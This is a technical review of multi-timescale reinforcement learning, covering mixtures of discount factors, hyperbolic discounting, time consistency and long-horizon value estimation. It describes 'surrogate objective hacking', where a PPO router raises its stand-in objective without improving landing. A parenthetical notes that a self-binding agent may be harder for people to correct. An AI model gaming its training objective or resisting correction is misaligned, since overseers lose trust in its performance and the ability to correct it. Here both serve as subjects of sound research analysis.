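It then changes the score of table i in proportion to δwᵢ(Qᵢ − Q_mix). Suppose two tables with equal weights give values of 5 and 35, so the mixture gives 20. If the target is 26, δ is 6, and the update moves weight towards the table that gives 35. If the target is 14, δ is −6, and the update moves weight towards the table that gives 5.

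Samiei and colleagues trained the agent on three grid-world tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each. In the first, it had to collect 40 scattered rewards. In the second, it had to reach a goal worth 40 while avoiding lava. In the third, it had to collect an expiring jackpot worth 36 and eight small rewards worth 0.5 each. The maximum return in each task was 40, and the agent's returns stayed between 36 and 40 across ten random seeds, comparable to those achieved with the best single discount factors.

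In the last task, a return of 36 can mean that the agent took the jackpot and none of the small rewards. It learned to take the jackpot on every seed, but collected the small rewards less consistently. Samiei and colleagues suggest that too little time remained after the jackpot.

The weights are weaker evidence that the gate finds the right horizon. In the goal task, the gate favoured an effective discount factor on eight of the ten seeds, but seven of the ten available factors were effective, so random choice would have done almost as well. In the jackpot task, only three factors worked well. The paper accounts for nine seeds in that task, and the gate favoured one of the three good factors on four of them and a poor factor on the other five. The agent still took the jackpot in some cases where an ordinary agent with the discount factor it favoured failed, so the mixture may help even when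 the largest weight is on a poor factor. The tables also carried over values learned in the earlier tasks, which may have helped too.

The designers helped the agent by resetting its exploration and learning rates at each task switch and choosing a starting learning rate for each task by hand. They didn't compare it with an agent that weighted the ten tables equally, so the results don't show how much the gate contributes.

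*Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning by Value Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) extends learned weights to neural networks. A decoder reconstructs the sequence of future rewards from Q-values at several discount factors. Training penalises errors in both the reconstructed rewards and the values, which pushes the heads towards values consistent with a single reward sequence. Reconstructing rewards this way resembles inverting the matrix L described earlier, except that the decoder can learn which reward sequences are typical of the task. An attention mechanism then uses the current observation to weight the Q-values, and the weighted sum trains the policy. The abstract reports significant improvements over leading methods on simulated robots and in CARLA, a driving simulator, and consistent gains with SAC, DrQ-v2 and PPO.

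### Two failures on LunarLander

The case against learned weights comes from Sun (2026), in *Representation over Routing*. Sun trained PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, on LunarLander with four value heads, at γ = 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The agent pays a small penalty for firing its main engine and earns 100 points for landing. Each head i gives its own estimate Aᵢ of an action's advantage, and a router combines them:

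A_w = Σ wᵢAᵢ, where wⱼ = exp(zⱼ)/Σ exp(zᵢ)

PPO increases an objective made up of these advantages, each multiplied by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The intended way to increase it is to make good actions more likely. But if the router belongs to the actor, training can also change the scores zⱼ. By the rule for differentiating a softmax, the derivative of wᵢ with respect to zⱼ is wᵢ(1 − wⱼ) when i = j and −wᵢwⱼ otherwise. Therefore

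∂A_w/∂zⱼ = wⱼAⱼ − wⱼ Σ wᵢAᵢ = wⱼ(Aⱼ − A_w)

The derivative is positive for every head whose advantage is above the current mixture. Training therefore moves weight towards the head with the highest advantage, whether or not that head's estimate is correct. The table shows this for a good and a bad action, with invented advantages and equal weights.

| γ | Advantage of good action | Change in score | Advantage of bad action | Change in score |
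|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.49 | −0.2 | +0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.42 | −0.5 | +0.42 |
| 0.99 | 2 | −0.04 | −2 | +0.04 |
| 0.999 | 6 | +0.96 | −6 | −0.96 |

The router can raise the combined advantage from 2.2 to almost 6 after the good action by choosing the longest horizon, and from −2.2 to almost −0.2 after the bad action by choosing the shortest. Both changes improve the objective without making the agent any better at landing. In theory, they should cancel out, because each head's advantages average to zero over the actions the policy takes in a state. But a batch from LunarLander rarely contains the same state twice, so the router can fit the noise in individual samples.

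Sun calls this surrogate objective hacking, because the router improves PPO's stand-in for reward without improving the reward itself. In the experiment, the training loss fell, but the return soon dropped below zero. The weights swung rapidly between heads, as expected from the table when good and bad actions are mixed.

Sun then stopped the policy gradient from reaching the weights and gave more weight to heads with smaller temporal-difference errors. This is a common way to combine several estimates of the same quantity, but heads with different discount factors estimate different quantities. Suppose an unexpected fault costs the agent one point per step for the next 100 steps. Even if every head was as accurate as possible beforehand, the fault produces an error of 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, 63 at 0.99 and 95 at 0.999. A short-horizon head has small errors because it leaves out most of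 the future. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a network to choose γ by minimising temporal-difference error.

On LunarLander, almost all the weight went to the head with γ = 0.5. The critic's loss was the lowest of any variant, but the agent hovered to avoid crashing, often until the episode timed out.

### Letting one horizon train the actor

Sun's remedy, target decoupling, keeps all four heads in the critic but trains the actor only on advantages at γ = 0.999, so the other heads serve only as an auxiliary task. Short-to-Long also bases the agent's choices on a single horizon. *Self-organization of action hierarchy and compositionality by reinforcement learning* (2019), which predates both, defined the policy's objective with a single discount factor and used value functions at other discount factors as an auxiliary task that the researchers found critical.

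Sun compared the decoupled agent with ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99 over 3,000 episodes, using five random seeds. The decoupled agent passed 200 points, the usual threshold for solving the task, after about 1,500 episodes and peaked at about 240, while ordinary PPO stayed near 150. Sun calls the improvement statistically significant but reports no significance test. Five seeds on a single task are also weak evidence for a general rule.

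The comparison also changes two things together, because the decoupled agent has extra heads and its actor uses γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99. Testing an ordinary agent at γ = 0.999 would show how much the longer horizon contributes. Sun cites the decoupled critic's lower loss as evidence of better features, but that loss is an average over four heads, and the short-horizon heads naturally have small errors.

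Target decoupling avoids disagreement between the heads, but someone still has to choose the actor's γ. In an online discussion of *Representation over Routing*, a commenter who appears to be Sun accepted that 0.999 may be too noisy for highly random tasks and suggested 0.95 or 0.99. The commenter also reported that an actor trained at γ = 0.5 goes back to hovering.

### Would calibrating the heads help?

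Both failures arise partly because the heads' estimates have different scales. A designer could rescale each head's advantages to the same average and spread before combining them. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) does this for a legged robot with an arm, though its critics cover different groups of rewards rather than different horizons.

Experiments with action chunks, sequences of actions that an agent commits to before choosing again, show that scale can matter a lot. In *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that compared raw Q-values for chunks of different lengths always chose the shortest chunk. Correcting for the discount helped on easier tasks, but performance still dropped sharply on longer ones. The method worked best when it compared the value of each chunk length with a separate baseline for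 that length. *ACSAC* (2026) proves that Q-values for different chunk lengths are comparable if the agent is assumed to follow the same policy after each chunk. Samiei and colleagues' tables meet that condition, but their discount factors differ, so a shared policy doesn't put them on the same scale.

Calibration would stop a learned router from favouring a head just because its numbers are large, but the router could still use the shortcut that Sun found. If four heads had independent advantages with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, picking the largest each time would raise the average from 0 to about 1.03 without changing any actions. (Real heads are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.) For weights based on prediction error, dividing each head's error by its usual size would remove the automatic preference for γ = 0.5. The weights would then favour whichever head is predicting better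 than it usually does, but that head's horizon may not be the one that earns the most reward.

Blocking the gradient and making the scales comparable can work together. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to reach goals from recorded data. Their method, GITA, estimates values at several scales by treating k steps as one, with the same γ and the same cost of 1 per combined step at every scale. All its values therefore lie in the same range. In their simplified model, getting Δ steps closer to a goal d steps away has an advantage of

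γ^((d−Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k))/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 25, a goal 50 steps away gives an advantage of 17.3 at k = 1 and 2.4 at k = 10. For a goal 1,000 steps away, the advantages are 0.001 and 0.93. A large advantage here usually means the scale suits the distance, so it makes sense to give that scale more influence. GITA weights each recorded example by the average of exp(βA) over the scales, where A is the advantage and β is a fixed constant. The policy can't improve its own objective by changing these weights.

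Across a set of maze and robot-arm tasks, GITA's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than the best fixed-k method's, which its designers had tuned for each environment. A version of GITA that used only the scale with the largest advantage did significantly worse on the maze tasks. In one large maze, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 87% for the full method. So even when the scales are comparable, choosing the largest advantage discards useful information.

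Mixtures of Q-values are not vulnerable to Sun's first failure in the same form. Albelaihi and Altahhan's weights come from a formula, so no gradient reaches them. Samiei and colleagues' update contains almost the same expression as Sun's, wᵢ(Qᵢ − Q_mix), but multiplies it by the error δ. When the mixture's value exceeds the target, δ is negative and the update moves weight away from the largest Q-values.

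Their gate could still suffer from a version of the second failure, because it learns from an error that doesn't measure how well the agent behaves. If the table for discount factor γ is exact and the environment isn't random, Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′), so the table's undiscounted error is

r + V(s′) − Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)V(s′)

Suppose the only reward ahead is the jackpot of 36, 50 steps beyond the next state. The error is about 0.19 for γ = 0.992, one of the best discount factors in that task. For γ = 1 it is zero, and for γ = 0.5 it is almost zero because the distant jackpot has almost no value in the table.

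Samiei and colleagues prove that the gate finds the best horizon, but they assume that the best horizon's table also has the smallest undiscounted error. With exact tables and no randomness, this assumption can hold only if γ = 1 is best, and γ = 1 wasn't among the best settings in any of their three tasks. In practice, the tables contain errors, so the gate may behave differently. But far from the jackpot, if most of the weight is already on γ = 0.5, δ is close to zero and the gate receives almost no correction, which could explain some of its poor choices in the last task.

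## When is non-exponential discounting reasonable, and does it make an agent change its plans?

An agent that mixes several discount factors in fixed proportions follows a discount curve that isn't exponential. Such a curve makes sense if the agent doesn't know how likely it is to survive long enough to collect a reward. But it can lead the agent to change its plans even when nothing unexpected happens.

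### An unknown risk of ending

A known, constant chance of the episode ending justifies an ordinary discount factor, as the first section explained. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked what happens when the risk is constant but unknown. Write λ for the hazard rate, the risk of ending per unit of time. If the agent knows λ, its chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which equals γᵗ with γ = e^(−λ). Now suppose it knows only that λ came from an exponential distribution with mean k, in which small risks are more likely than large ones. Averaging the chance of survival over all possible values of λ gives

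∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic curve that an agent can also build by averaging exponential ones. It flattens because high-risk episodes tend to end early, so the episodes that last are mostly low-risk. With k = 0.05, the chance of surviving the first 20 steps is 1/2, but an agent that gets that far has a 2/3 chance of surviving the next 20. Other beliefs about the risk give other curves. For example, if λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and k, the weight at delay t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

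Fedus and colleagues tested this argument in Pathworld, a task where the agent's only decision is which path to follow to the end. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i, so longer paths have larger rewards but expose the agent to more risk. The agent learns its values with no risk of dying. In each test episode, the environment draws a hidden λ from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05.

The true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 are tied for best at 2.22, and path 10 is worth 1.67. With a single discount factor of 0.975, path 4 is still best, but its value is 2.67 and path 10's is 0.80. The hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for agents with a single discount factor.

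This advantage depended on the agent having the right belief about the risk. When the agent assumed half the true k, its error rose to 0.814, worse than the best single γ. When the environment drew λ from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, barely better than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Pathworld also can't be used to test whether an agent keeps to its plans, because the agent makes only one decision.

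### Ten now or fifteen later

An agent that mixes γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 equally might have to choose between a reward of 10 at some point and a reward of 15 two steps later.

| When the agent compares them | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the 10 is available | 4.53 | 6.65 | 15 |
| One step before | 7.45 | 8.21 | 15 |
| When the 10 is available | 10 | 9.23 | 10 |

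The agent plans to wait for the 15, but once the 10 is available, it takes the 10 instead. Economists call this a preference reversal. From ten steps away, the head with γ = 0.5 gives both rewards almost no value, so the other head determines the choice. Once the 10 is available, the γ = 0.5 head values it at 10 and the 15 at only 3.75, a large enough difference to make the average favor the 10.

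A single discount factor can't produce this reversal. The agent compares 10γᵗ with 15γᵗ⁺², and γᵗ cancels, so it prefers to wait whenever γ² is above 2/3, however far away the rewards are. But *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites an experiment in which many people did reverse, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but choosing $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers its original plan when the later steps arrive. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, only exponential discounting guarantees this. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) explains that the relative weight of two future dates must stay the same as time passes. Each extra step of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same factor, which makes the discounting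 exponential.

Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. They proved that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, at every age, its weights for the remaining steps are proportional to the weights it gave those steps at the start. The starting curve can have any shape. For example, a hyperbolic agent can start with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and keep using 1/11, 1/12 and 1/13 for steps 10, 11 and 12 when it reaches step 10. It becomes inconsistent if it instead restarts the curve at 1 on every step.

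Lattimore and Hutter showed that the loss from inconsistent discounting can't exceed a sum of the changes in the weights over time, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in an exponential curve, do little harm. But large inconsistencies can be disastrous. In one of their examples, an agent can stop and collect 1/2 now, or wait while the reward rises to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. If it gives full weight to the current and next steps and none to anything later, it always prefers to wait one more step and never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would stop at 3/4, because waiting for 4/5 would be worth only 0.72.

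Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which weights the future in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely have serious problems because few games have rewards that keep improving like this.

### Ignoring, anticipating or preventing a reversal

An agent whose preferences will change can ignore the change, anticipate it, or bind itself to its original plan. Another example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how much this choice matters. The agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, which ends the task. Otherwise it gets 1 on the first step and must then choose either 3 on the second step, or 1 on the second step and 3 on the third. On the first step, it weights rewards on the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. On the second step, it weights rewards on the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

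| Agent | What it does | Rewards | Value by its first-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | Plans to wait for the last reward, then takes the 3 early | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
| Anticipates the change | Takes the 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Binds itself | Waits for the last reward | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

On the second step, taking the 3 is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6, so an agent that hasn't committed itself to waiting will take the 3. Ignoring the change gives the worst result. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who discounts by 1/(1 + t) and behaves this way, always planning to quit later but never quitting.

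An agent that anticipates the change works backwards from its later choices, treating each future step as a separate player with its own weights. It looks for a plan in which no player would gain by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter proved that at least one exists in their setting, but there may be several. The agent that kept waiting for a larger fraction has two, one that stops on odd steps and earns 1/2, and one that stops on even steps and earns 2/3. If the agent expects to stop on the next step, waiting is better; otherwise, stopping now is better. To plan this way, an agent also needs to know exactly how its discounting will change.

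Binding gives the best result by the first-step weights, but it requires some way of removing the later choice. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of people who put money in Christmas savings accounts so that they can't spend it early. Pigeons, too, have learned in experiments to commit themselves to the patient option. (Binding may also make an artificial agent harder for people to correct, as a later section discusses.)

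### Does surviving justify the reversal?

The agent that switches from the 15 to the 10 may still be consistent. It has survived ten more steps, so it has more information about the risk than when it made its plan, and that can be a good reason to change the plan.

Survival is evidence, but it favours waiting. Treat the equal mixture as a belief that the chance of surviving each step is either 0.5 or 0.99, with both equally likely at the start. After ten steps, Bayes' rule gives the safer possibility a probability of

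0.99¹⁰/(0.99¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.999

The 15 is then worth about 14.69, so an agent that has learned from its survival waits as planned. An agent that takes the 10 has gone back to its original even odds, ignoring the evidence of surviving ten steps.

The same is true of Sozou's hyperbolic curve. After t steps of survival, the expected hazard falls from k to k/(1 + kt), and the chance of surviving u more steps is

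(1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + u)) = 1/(1 + [k/(1 + kt)]u)

This is again a hyperbola, but a flatter one. Its weights are the original weights for the remaining steps, divided by the weight for step t, so the updated agent is time-consistent by the rule that Lattimore and Hutter proved.

Dasgupta and Maskin raised this objection to using Sozou's model to explain preference reversals. In one of their examples, a person decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 instead of eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, many people would put it off. In Sozou's model, the person should become more determined to do it on April 1, because the task hasn't gone away so far, which makes it less likely to go away later.

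Researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean either being more patient in choices with long delays than in separate choices with short ones, or changing one's mind about the same choice as its date approaches. Sozou's argument supports the difference in patience but not the change of mind. An agent might reasonably start with fresh uncertainty for a new offer whose risks it hasn't observed, but not for an offer it has been watching for ten steps.

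Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proved more generally that an agent's preferences never reverse if it maximises expected utility and discounts only because a reward may become unavailable. This holds for any survival curve in which the chance of receiving the reward falls steadily from 1 towards 0 as the delay grows. Preferences can reverse if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility, for example because it gives extra weight to outcomes that are certain, as people often do.

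A reversal can be rational if the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen in 10 hours, while the blackberries are worth 13 and should ripen in 20. Other birds take the fruit at a rate of 5% per hour. As judged at the start, each crop has a 4% chance of ripening early in each hour before its expected time.

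At the start, the raspberries are worth 6.79 and the blackberries 7.53. After 10 hours without either crop ripening early, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries 9.45. The blackberries were the better choice at the start only because they might ripen early. After those 10 hours, that chance has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the raspberries are ready to eat. The bird could have planned from the start to switch if neither crop ripened early, so it isn't abandoning its plan. The choice between 10 and 15 involves no such new information.

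### When preferences reduce to a discounted sum

In the examples so far, the agent maximises some weighted sum of rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the broader claim that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true. They start from preferences over histories and over gambles between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions that an agent might experience.

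Four of their five conditions are the standard ones for maximising expected utility:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, mixing the same third outcome into both with the same probability doesn't change that.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

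The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Let x be one step of experience, xA the history in which x comes before A, and u the agent's utility. Then for every x there must be a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 such that

u(xA) − u(xB) = γ(x)[u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward function r and discount function γ satisfy

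u(xh) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h)

for every step x and history h. The discount can depend on what happens during the step, but not on how far away the step is. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a related conclusion, that an undiscounted sum of rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an extra additivity condition. Without it, each step may also need a multiplier, which plays the role of γ(x).

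The mixture of 0.5 and 0.99 fails the fifth condition. Taking the 10 now is worth 0.77 more than waiting for the 15, but when one uneventful step is added before both, the 15 is worth 0.76 more. No γ(x) between 0 and 1 can turn a positive difference into a negative one.

Letting the reward depend on the step number solves this. The designer can multiply each reward by the original weight for its step, and the agent can then maximise the plain sum. Bowling and colleagues explicitly allow rewards that the designer has already discounted. A hyperbolic curve fixed at the start therefore fits the reward hypothesis, but a curve that restarts on every step doesn't, because the agent is no longer maximising one fixed sum.

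Some goals can't be reduced to a single reward for reasons unrelated to time. Suppose a taxi must arrive as quickly as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. A slow route within the budget is better than a fast one that exceeds it. But if there is an even chance that the taxi will make a very economical trip instead, the fast route may fit the average budget and become the better choice. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that such constrained goals don't always reduce to a single reward.

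### Combining objectives with different time preferences

Agents often have to serve several objectives or several people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) showed that this causes problems when their discount factors differ. In its example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Playing earns 0.5 on an objective with γ = 0.5, and working earns 0.3 on an objective with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted values.

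| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proved that no fixed way of combining the objectives can avoid this in general. His proof assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the usual expected-utility conditions, that the combination is time-consistent, and that it ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

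The central step of the proof is short. Compare two plans that begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in their values for the two objectives from the next step on. The immediate rewards cancel, so from today's point of view the combined difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Time consistency requires the combination to have its own discount factor, γ_c, which gives

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

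For plans with D₂ = 0, the equation reduces to γ₁ = γ_c. For plans with D₁ = 0, it reduces to γ₂ = γ_c, so the two objectives must have the same discount factor. For work and play, γ_c would have to be both 0.9 and 0.5.

The agent can avoid changing its plan by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned. The combined reward for an action now depends on the agent's history, which is the meaning of "non-Markovian" in the title.

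An agent that stays consistent in this way follows its first-day preferences forever. After ten days, play has only about 0.3% of the weight of work, so the agent will hardly ever play again. Pitis argues that people shouldn't be stuck with the preferences of their ancestors. One of his alternatives resets the weights every N steps, so the agent plays once in each period. Another, historical discounting, moves the weights slightly back towards the current preferences after each step.

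He tested historical discounting in a version of the problem where the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. An agent that cared only about its current preferences scored 2.635 by the first day's standards. An agent that kept 90% of its old weights at each step scored 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200, and still switched to playing every ten days. So a small amount of inconsistency can let later preferences count without giving up much of the original plan.

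### What the agent has to remember

An agent that mixes discount factors for a single reward can use the same rule as Pitis. If head i starts with weight wᵢ, its weight at step t should be

wᵢγᵢᵗ/(w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …)

Updating a belief about an unknown risk after surviving t steps gives the same result. With equal starting weights for γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the γ = 0.99 head has 99.9% of the weight after ten steps. An agent with fixed discount factors needs to remember only the step number and its starting weights. If the discount factors depend on states or actions, it needs to keep one running product for each objective, as Pitis proposed, but this is still much less than the full history.

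*Decoupling Time and Risk* applies this rule to the hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues, which restarted its discount curve at every step because it always used the same weights. The paper also lets the designer choose the agent's attitude to risk separately from its discount curve. Discounting for the risk that the episode will end only lowers the average value of a later reward. A risk-averse agent also avoids variation in the total reward, and may accept a lower average to reduce it.

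The paper illustrates this with a grid where the agent can head for one of six targets, which are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 moves away. Most targets give one of two rewards with equal probability. The table shows the best target for each combination of discount curve and attitude to risk.

| Attitude to risk | γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 moves, pays 70 or 0 | 2 moves, pays 40 or 0 |
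| Moderately averse | 6 moves, pays 40 or 10 | 10 moves, pays 70 or 20 |
| Strongly averse | 8 moves, always pays 20 | 12 moves, pays 40 or 30 |

Compared with exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, the hyperbolic curve penalises the first few steps of delay more heavily and later steps less. Changing to it therefore makes the risk-neutral agent switch to the nearest gamble. Both risk-averse agents place little value on the nearby gambles, so they switch to a more distant target with a safer payoff. The discount curve and the level of risk aversion are set separately, but the effect of changing one depends on the other.

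A risk-averse agent also has to remember how much reward it has collected. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1. If the agent subtracts more than 2 points from the average per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, the agent keeps a running total of its rewards and rescales it on each step to match the discounting of future rewards.

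The paper also tested the time-consistent rule on 50 Atari games, using a hyperbolic curve, ten heads and no risk aversion. The consistent agent scored higher than one that restarted its curve on 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Some of this improvement came from the step number, which only the consistent agent received. When the restarting agent received it too, the consistent agent scored higher on 33 games, with a median improvement of 8%.

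The consistent agent also beat an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 on 40 games. On 36 games, it beat an agent that learned the same ten heads but acted only on the one with the largest γ. These results are weaker evidence for hyperbolic discounting because neither of the other agents received the step number. The consistent agent's weights also move towards the largest-γ head as a game goes on, so late in a long game it acts much like an agent with a single large γ. Giving the step number to an agent that acts only on that head would show whether hyperbolic weighting early in the game helps, but the paper doesn't report this test.

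## How can an agent plan further ahead than its value estimates are reliable?

Late in a long game, the time-consistent agent in the previous section acts almost entirely on its largest discount factor, so it needs accurate long-horizon values. These are the hardest values to learn because temporal-difference learning has to pass information about a distant reward back through every state in between. Researchers have found several ways to pass it back in fewer steps while keeping γ close to 1.

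### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and gives a reward only at the end. With one-step updates, information about the reward reaches the first state through a chain of 1,000 updates. Each update copies the error in the next state's estimate and adds some of its own. If every update adds 0.01 in the same direction and γ is 1, the first state's estimate is off by 10.

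Random errors partly cancel out. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) derives a typical error of √(H × L) for the first value, where H is the number of steps and L is the mean squared temporal-difference error. Over 1,000 steps, if each update is typically wrong by 0.01, the first value is wrong by about √(1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.32. The training loss measures only the error in each update, so a small loss doesn't guarantee accurate values.

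Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a simulated combination lock. The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared a version of deep Q-learning that bootstraps after every step with one that adds up 64 rewards before bootstrapping. The two had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its Q-values, and these errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

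The table counts the links in the chain for the 1,000-step task.

| How values pass back | Links |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 1,000 |
| Ten steps at a time | 100 |
| Subgoals 32 steps apart, with single steps in between | about 63 |
| Subgoals 100 steps apart, with ten-step chunks in between | 20 |
| Repeated halving of the route | about 10 |

The counts for subgoals follow *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026). If a 1,000-step task has subgoals c steps apart, there are 1,000/c links at the subgoal level and c links within each stretch between subgoals. The total is smallest when c is about 32. With ten-step chunks between subgoals, the total becomes 1,000/c + c/10, which is smallest at c = 100. The paper presents this count as intuition, not a guarantee, because it ignores sampling error and how the two levels affect each other during learning.

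### Longer backups and subgoals

A ten-step backup adds up ten recorded rewards and then bootstraps once, using the value estimate from ten steps later multiplied by γ¹⁰. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), the accumulated error then scales with 1/(1 − γ¹⁰) instead of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999, that is about 100 instead of 1,000. The agent still discounts each step by 0.999, so its objective stays the same.

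The drawback, as with *Composite Q-learning*, is that the recorded actions may be worse than the agent's current choices. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* gives the squared error of the first value as approximately

(H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²Ā²

where n is the number of steps in each backup and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions. With the numbers used above, one-step backups give an error of 0.32 whatever the quality of the recorded actions. Ten-step backups reduce this to 0.13 if the recorded actions are worse by an average of 0.0001 per step, but increase it to 0.91 if they are worse by 0.001. The best n therefore depends on the data, and can vary from one recorded step to the next.

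Committing to a chunk of actions adds another condition, which *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) calls open-loop consistency. Roughly, replaying a recorded sequence without reacting along the way must lead to the same states as in the data. Suppose a person steering a robot arm adjusted its grip whenever a cup began to slip. The recorded actions worked because the person was reacting to the cup, so a robot that replays them blindly may drop it.

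Park and colleagues also tested whether more data could make up for long chains. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. A robot arm had to move eight cubes into place in one task and solve puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons in two others. In the fourth, a humanoid had to cross a giant maze. Three standard reinforcement learning methods and one imitation method failed completely on the cubes, and on the other tasks they often stopped improving well short of full success. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons. Larger networks, transformers and seven other changes did not solve the problem, although some helped in the maze.

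Adding up 25 or 50 rewards per backup improved results substantially on many of the tasks. Other tasks needed a change to the policy as well. Even with perfect values, the right action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole maze, which is hard for one network to learn. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, therefore divides the work:

1. A policy trained by imitation proposes 32 subgoals, based on where recorded runs went over the next 25 or 50 steps.
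2. A value function trained with 25- or 50-step backups picks the best subgoal.
3. A second imitation policy chooses actions that lead towards that subgoal.

SHARSA, in its basic form or with an extra value function for choosing actions, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks. It didn't master all of them, and it sometimes scored lower with more data. The basic form assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, because the agent copies it between subgoals. The discount factor is still 0.999 per step, so the objective hasn't changed. But SHARSA estimates the value of the recorded behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour, which may limit how far it can improve on the data.

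### Models that jump a random distance

An agent can also look ahead by predicting where it will be. An ordinary model predicts only the next state, so looking 100 steps ahead means repeatedly feeding the model its own predictions, and the errors compound. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced the γ-model, which directly predicts the state a random number of steps ahead. The probability of looking k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so the average is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 for γ = 0.9.

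These probabilities are proportional to the discount weights, which makes it easy to calculate a value:

Q(s, a) = (average reward in the predicted states)/(1 − γ)

If 30% of the predicted states have a reward of 1 and the rest have none, the Q-value at γ = 0.9 is 3. The agent can use the same model for a different reward without retraining it, as long as the agent's policy stays the same.

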